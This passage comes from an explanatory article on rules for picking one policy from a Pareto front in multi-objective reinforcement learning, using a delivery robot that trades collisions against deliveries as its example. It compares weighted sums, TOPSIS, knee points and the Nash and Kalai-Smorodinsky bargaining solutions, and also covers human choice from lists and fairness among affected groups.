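$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in PF} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i V_i^{\pi}.$$

*C-MORL* (2024) stores each policy it finds with its expected returns, and looks up the best one when a user supplies weights. The company can change the weights without retraining and see in advance which policy each set of weights would select, but it still has to decide how much weight to give collisions.

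*Adaptive Alignment* (2024) describes adjusting the choice in small steps. If a user finds the robot too risky, the software can switch to the next safer policy on the front, for example from C to B.

Choosing a policy from the Pareto front with a weighted sum misses the same policies as optimising a weighted sum from the start. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods. Before it has to recharge, it can complete three rides in the first, two in the second, or one in each. No weighted sum selects one ride in each, but maximising the product of the two ride counts does, because the product is zero for the other plans.

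The product has to apply to each run separately here, because alternating between the two one-sided plans would do better on average, but every run would leave one of the neighbourhoods without service.

### Distance to the ideal point

The ideal point combines the best figure on each objective, here 1 collision and 40 deliveries. The nadir point combines the worst figures on the front, 40 collisions and 20 deliveries. Normalisation by range gives each policy a score from 0 at the nadir $N_i$ to 1 at the ideal $I_i$, and the rule picks the policy closest to a score of 1 on everything:

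$$s_i^{\pi} = \frac{V_i^{\pi} - N_i}{I_i - N_i}, \qquad \pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi \in PF} \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} (1 - s_i^{\pi})^2}.$$

| Policy | Safety score | Delivery score | Distance to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

C is the closest. The company didn't state any weights, but the ranges set an exchange rate, as they do in a weighted sum of rescaled figures.

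If the company replaces collisions with their logarithm, the same policies remain on the front, but B's distance becomes 0.66 and C's 0.69, so the company picks B. The choice also depends on how distance is defined. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (Gaudrie, le Riche and colleagues, 2019) mentions a family of distances for this purpose. One of them adds up the shortfalls, and on the logarithmic scale it switches the choice back to C.

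Removing a policy that nobody chose can also change the result. Without D, the worst collision figure on the front is 10 and the best delivery figure is 34. C now has the lowest possible safety score and a distance of 1, while B's distance is 0.53, so the company switches from C to B.

Even a useless policy can change the choice if the software takes the ranges from all candidates instead of from the front. Suppose an engineer adds a policy with 400 collisions and 30 deliveries. The difference between 10 and 40 collisions is now small relative to the range, and D wins with a distance of 0.10, against 0.30 for C. *PEJWAK* (2026) reports a similar case in which adding one option, dominated by all the others, reversed the order of three pairs. Removing any single option from that dataset changed at least one range, but five of the removals didn't reverse any pair.

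Many engineers use a variant called TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution), which also rewards distance from the worst point. If $S^+$ is the distance to the ideal and $S^-$ the distance to the nadir, the score is

$$\frac{S^-}{S^- + S^+}.$$

*A Multi-Objective Capacity-Constrained Optimization of Corn Planting Scheduling* (2025) uses TOPSIS to choose a planting schedule from a front, and cites a review that describes TOPSIS as the most common method for this step. The paper's version divides each figure by the square root of the sum of squares for that objective. With equal weights, B then scores 0.82 and C scores 0.76. Normalising by range instead puts C ahead, at 0.73 to 0.67.

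*TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) reviews attempts to stop these reversals. Earlier work traced the reversals to the normalisation and the ideal points, which both depend on the available options, so the remedy is to fix both in advance. *PEJWAK* proves that its score for each option does not depend on the other options once the designer fixes the bounds, weights and directions of improvement.

Fixed bounds make the choice stable, but the designer has to choose them, and they set the exchange rate between collisions and deliveries. If the company scores both on a fixed scale from 0 to 40, B is slightly closer to the ideal than C (0.28 against 0.29). If the scale for collisions runs from 0 to 100 instead, C is closer (0.18 against 0.25).

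### Knee points

A knee is a point where the front bends sharply, so a small improvement in one objective requires a large sacrifice in another. Gaudrie and colleagues cite an argument for emphasising knees when nobody knows the user's preferences.

With two objectives, a simple way to find a knee is to draw a line between the two ends of the front and pick the policy farthest beyond it. After normalisation by range, the line joins A and D, and a policy's distance beyond it is

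$$\frac{s_1^{\pi} + s_2^{\pi} - 1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This is 0.28 for B and 0.33 for C, so C is the knee. Moving from C to D adds only a quarter as many deliveries per extra collision as moving from B to C.

The formula ranks policies by the sum of their scores, so it selects the same policy as an equally weighted sum on 0–1 scales. The front has no knee if the company measures safety in shifts per collision, the scale on which no weighted sum selects B or C. A bend shows where the trade-off gets worse, but not whether it was acceptable before that point.

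### The largest minimum

Another rule looks at each policy's worst score and picks the policy whose worst score is highest:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in PF} \min_i s_i^{\pi}.$$

With the range scores above, the minimum is 0.5 for B, 0.7 for C and 0 for A and D, so C wins.

The rule compares levels on different objectives, so it needs a common scale. Suppose the company uses the share of shifts without a collision and the share of 40 orders that the robot delivers. If no shift has more than one collision, D scores 0.96 on collisions and 1 on deliveries, while C scores 0.99 and 0.85. D wins, although it is the most dangerous policy on the front. A 4% chance of a collision isn't comparable to 4% of orders going undelivered, even though both objectives are measured as shares between 0 and 1.

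The rule also ignores everything except the lowest score, so a policy that scores 0.5 and 0.5 ties with one that scores 0.5 and 0.9. Applying the Pareto filter first removes the worse of the two.

### Nash's bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for two people who must agree on an outcome or accept a fallback. With objectives in place of people, the rule multiplies each policy's gains over the fallback d:

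$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi:\, V^{\pi} \ge d} \prod_{i=1}^{k} (V_i^{\pi} - d_i).$$

Changing a unit multiplies every product by the same number, and shifting a zero point has no effect if the company shifts the fallback with it. The fallback makes a compromise possible because it is a fixed reference level. Without one, a complete ranking that doesn't depend on units and zero points must be a strict priority order.

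The choice of fallback largely determines the winner.

| Fallback: collisions, deliveries | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0 | 100 | 30 | – | – | A |
| 20, 15 | 95 | 225 | 190 | – | B |
| 40, 20 | 0 | 350 | 420 | 0 | C |
| 1,000, 0 | 19,980 | 29,850 | 33,660 | 38,400 | D |

A dash means the policy is worse than the fallback on some objective. The second row fits a situation where human couriers now make 15 deliveries per shift with 20 collisions per 1,000 shifts. But if the alternative is no delivery service at all, the fallback is zero collisions and zero deliveries. Every policy then has more collisions than the fallback, so the rule can't choose any of them.

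Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, provided that mixtures of available options are also available and some option beats the fallback on every objective:

- Pareto optimality: no available option dominates the chosen one.
- Symmetry: if swapping the objectives leaves the problem unchanged, both objectives gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing an objective's unit or zero point doesn't change the choice.
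- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that weren't chosen doesn't change the choice if the fallback stays the same.

The last condition means that C still wins after the company deletes D, as long as the fallback stays at 40 collisions and 20 deliveries. If the software resets the fallback to the worst figures on the remaining front, B wins. Scale invariance doesn't cover nonlinear changes of scale, such as taking the logarithm of collisions. With that change and the original fallback, B beats C by 20.8 to 19.4.

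Symmetry makes sense for people with equal claims but is harder to justify for objectives, because the designer decides how many there are. If the company splits deliveries equally into morning and afternoon objectives, deliveries enter the product twice. This changes the winner from B to C when the couriers' figures are the fallback.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that looks at how much of its possible gain each objective receives. The benefit ratio is 0 at the fallback and 1 at the ideal point. The solution is the point on the front where all the ratios are equal. A finite list may not contain such a point, so Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, use a version that maximises the smallest ratio:

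$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in PF} \min_i \frac{V_i^{\pi} - d_i}{I_i - d_i}.$$

With the nadir as the fallback, the ratios are the range scores and C wins. If the company may randomise, it can make the ratios exactly equal by using C on about 94% of shifts and D on the rest, which would give each objective 72% of its possible gain.

For two objectives, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and restricted monotonicity. Restricted monotonicity means that adding options never lowers the score on any objective, provided the fallback and the ideal point stay the same. Nash's solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives instead of this condition.

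To see how Nash's rule violates restricted monotonicity, suppose the company can mix three options whose benefit ratios for deliveries and safety are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75). If an engineer adds an option at (1, 0.7), Nash's rule picks that instead, so safety falls from 0.75 to 0.7 although all the earlier options are still available. With the added option, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule picks a mixture that gives both objectives about 0.77.

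Their own rule can change its choice when an unchosen option is removed. With a fallback of 26 collisions and 18 deliveries, which rules out D, and an ideal calculated from the remaining policies, the smallest ratio is 0.75 for B and 0.64 for C, so the rule picks B. If the company deletes A, the best available collision figure rises from 1 to 5, which raises C's smallest ratio to 0.76, and the rule picks C. Nash's rule picks C in both cases.

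According to *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021), this characterisation doesn't extend to three or more objectives. The rule is still invariant to units and zero points, but small changes to its definition can remove that invariance. Gaudrie and colleagues look for the policy closest to the straight line between the ideal and the nadir. They give an example with three objectives and five options in which tripling the scale of two objectives changes which option is closest.

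Binois and colleagues warn that the choice also depends strongly on the fallback and changes when an objective is rescaled nonlinearly. A player might even choose a scale to influence the result. They propose replacing each candidate's score on each objective with its rank among all candidates, which stays the same under any increasing transformation. In one test with 5,000 candidates, the chosen option ranked roughly 1,200th on each of two objectives.

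But ranks depend on which candidates the engineers tried. Among the robot's five policies, B and C tie under this rule. If the engineers add a policy with 7 collisions and 29 deliveries, B wins. B dominates the new policy, so nobody would use it, but adding it lowers C's safety rank. Binois and colleagues acknowledge that their solution depends on how the candidates are sampled, though they consider this harder to manipulate than the scale of a single objective.

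### What each rule needs

In the table, "stable" means that the change can't alter the choice, provided that the designer converts any weights, bounds or fallback.

| Rule | What someone must supply | New unit or zero point | Curved scale | Unchosen policy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum afterwards | Exchange rates | Stable | Can change | Stable |
| Distance to ideal, scaled by range | A definition of distance | Stable | Can change | Can change |
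| Knee, scaled by range | A measure of the bend | Stable | Can change | Can change |
| Largest minimum on fixed scores | A common scale for levels | Stable | Can change | Stable |
| Nash | A fallback | Stable | Can change | Stable if the fallback is fixed |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | A fallback | Stable | Can change | Can change |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky on ranks | A list of candidates | Stable | Stable | Can change |
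| A person's choice | A person and a display | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Applying the same increasing function to every fixed score does not change which policy has the largest minimum score. The geometric and bargaining rules also treat the objectives as equally important unless the designer adds weights. Binois and colleagues think their approach is unsuitable when one objective clearly matters more, but suggest that users can express milder preferences by stating limits and using them as the fallback.

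### Comparisons on the same data

*Sensitivity Assessment of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods in Chemical Engineering Optimization Applications* (Nabavi, Wang and Rangaiah, 2024) tested eight selection methods, including TOPSIS, on six datasets, some with only six or seven options and one with 120. It tried three changes that arguably shouldn't affect the choice: doubling an objective and adding 3, replacing an objective with its reciprocal (maximising 1/cost instead of minimising cost, for example), and removing about a tenth of the options.

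Weights were calculated from the data in three ways. The standard deviation and entropy methods give more weight to objectives that vary more, and CRITIC also accounts for correlations between objectives. The table shows how often the top choice changed across the 48 combinations of selection method and dataset. One of the eight selection methods uses no weights, so its results count in every row.

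| Source of the weights | New unit and zero point | Reciprocal | Options removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| CRITIC | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 11 | 1 |

Taking the reciprocal changed the winner in 21% to 27% of cases. The full rankings barely changed, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.95, but the change in winner still matters to a company that will use only the top policy.

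Cabral and Schachner (2025), in *Addressing Methodological Sensitivity in MCDM with a Systematic Pipeline Approach*, ranked nine cryptocurrencies using three kinds of normalisation, each with a weighted sum and with TOPSIS. The two rules always agreed on the winner, but the winner depended on the normalisation. Bitcoin came first when values were divided by their sum or by the square root of their sum of squares, and Binance Coin came first when they were normalised by range. The rules disagreed more about the middle of the ranking, where Dogecoin placed anywhere from fourth to seventh. Cabral and Schachner cite a survey that found 31 normalisation methods in use.

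*Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024) suggests repeating the selection with other normalisations, weights and rules to see whether the winner changes. Wolfert objects that such a test can't validate trade-offs that nobody has checked against people's preferences. If C won under every rule, the company would know that its choice didn't depend on which of those rules it used, but the rules might all share an assumption that the company rejects, such as that safety and deliveries are equally important.

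### How people choose from a list

A person who sees the four policies can consider things the formulas leave out, but the way the company presents the policies may affect the choice.

The number of options affected people's choices in several experiments, though none used Pareto fronts. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, showed people sets of 6 to 24 posters and compared each choice with the person's own earlier ratings. In the first experiment, with 17 people, some sets contained only posters the person had rated highly. People chose faster from these sets (5.9 seconds against 7.4) and looked at a smaller share of the options, but the gap in rating between the chosen poster and the best available one was larger and grew with the size of the set. The measure may explain part of this result, since ratings varied more within these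 sets and a careless choice could fall further below the best poster. In a second experiment, people first made a shortlist of favourites, which also sped up their choices without improving them.

A Pareto filter similarly leaves only options that are good in some way. If the result carries over, removing dominated policies won't by itself make people compare the remaining ones carefully.

Reducing the list to a single recommendation has drawbacks too. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people offered 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more likely to do one and more satisfied with their decision than people offered a single exercise. *Personalizing product sets to individual health priorities increases the healthfulness* found that people who saw a personalised subset of foods more often chose none of them and were less satisfied.

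A dominated option can act as a decoy that makes a similar but better option look more attractive. *Maximin Safety* (2015) describes an experiment in which adding an inferior pen raised the share of people who chose a Cross pen from 36% to 46%. However, *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) found no such effect in choices between lotteries, possibly because the lotteries were complicated enough to hide the dominance. If the company also displays energy use, E could be a decoy for B, because B dominates E and C doesn't. Deleting dominated policies before anyone sees the list avoids this risk.

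*Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (Das, 2026) models the effect of presentation order mathematically, without an experiment. In its example, a shopper values coffee at 8, juice at 7 and tea at 6, but may overlook coffee when all three appear together. If the shopper compares coffee with tea, and then the winner with juice, they choose coffee. This works if the pairwise preferences are consistent. A pairwise slack of 5 collisions puts A, B and C in a cycle, so whichever of the three enters the comparison last wins.

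The display can affect how well people read the figures. Gao, Nie and Li (2019), in *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation*, compared six ways to draw a front and found that none gave a complete picture. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) describes a comparison in which people retrieved individual values more accurately from parallel coordinates, which draw each option as a line across several vertical axes, than from tables or grids of scatterplots. For four policies and two objectives, a small table is probably enough.

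Software can also ask the user questions instead of showing the whole front. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) compared asking users to choose between two options, rank options or group them. Ranking worked best with a simulated user. The paper also tested the questions with real people, who judged job offers according to a description of someone else's preferences.

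If an AI model makes the choice, the result can still depend on the menu of options. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on classification tasks, with the possible labels as the options. On one dataset, adding an unrelated or similar label changed the top choice for 5% to 6% of items, and adding a near-copy of an existing label changed it for 15%. On items where the original choice was close, the rates were 14% to 16% and 31%, respectively.

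### When several people are affected

A manager who picks C gains four deliveries per shift compared with B, while pedestrians bear the extra collisions. Wolfert points out that adding up money can hide such a conflict, because a €1 million benefit to one person and a €1 million harm to another sum to zero even if the second person never accepted the outcome. Wolfert would first require every result to be acceptable to each person affected. If residents accept at most 5 collisions per 1,000 shifts and shopkeepers want at least 25 deliveries per shift, only B remains. If residents accept at most 3, no policy remains, and the two groups have to negotiate or someone has to overrule one of them.

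Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, treat each objective as the welfare of one user. They want a policy that is Pareto-optimal, treats identical users alike and favours transfers from better-off to worse-off users that narrow the gap between them. Their rule sorts the users' results from worst to best and gives the largest weight to the worst:

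$$G(V) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i V_{(i)}, \qquad V_{(1)} \le \dots \le V_{(k)}, \quad w_1 > \dots > w_k > 0.$$

Suppose one policy delivers 10 parcels to one district and 30 to another, while a second delivers 18 and 20. The first delivers more in total. With two weights that add up to 1, the rule prefers the second policy if the weight on the worse-off district is above about 0.56. As the weights become more equal, the rule approaches an ordinary sum, and as all the weight moves to the worst result, it approaches choosing the largest minimum. Whoever sets the weights therefore has to decide how many parcels in total the company should give up for a more equal distribution.

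This rule suits districts with equal claims to service, but it makes less sense for collisions and deliveries, which have no natural common scale. Neither approach determines who gets a say. The result affects pedestrians whether or not they are customers, so a company that consults only its customers has already favoured one side.

### The case for choosing late

Choosing from a finished front lets people compare results they can achieve. Before training, the company would have to decide in the abstract how many deliveries a collision is worth. Afterwards, it can choose between 30 deliveries with 5 collisions and 34 with 10. It can also see that moving from C to D adds only 6 deliveries but quadruples the collisions, which it could hardly have guessed beforehand.

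In radiotherapy, for example, doctors have to balance the dose to a tumour against damage to healthy organs. *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* describes the usual procedure, in which specialist planners explore the trade-offs and the physician only approves or rejects the result. In the study, physicians instead explored the attainable plans themselves and found a compromise for each patient.

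In *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*, two hospitals each explored such trade-offs on 10 past patients to set up an automated planner, then tested it on 20 others. The new plans were markedly better than the ones the hospitals had originally used. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing late, because the automated planner also replaced manual work.

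Choosing a policy after the Pareto front has been computed depends on the chooser's skill. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* reports that this step varies appreciably with the physician's experience and that inexperienced physicians find it demanding. Choosing this late is also impractical when an agent must choose a new compromise every few seconds.

A company that chooses late may also let the results influence its standards. If it had decided beforehand to accept at most 5 collisions, it would have to reject C. After seeing that C makes 4 more deliveries per shift, it might decide that 10 collisions was acceptable all along. The company can prevent this by writing down its collision limit before it sees the delivery figures.
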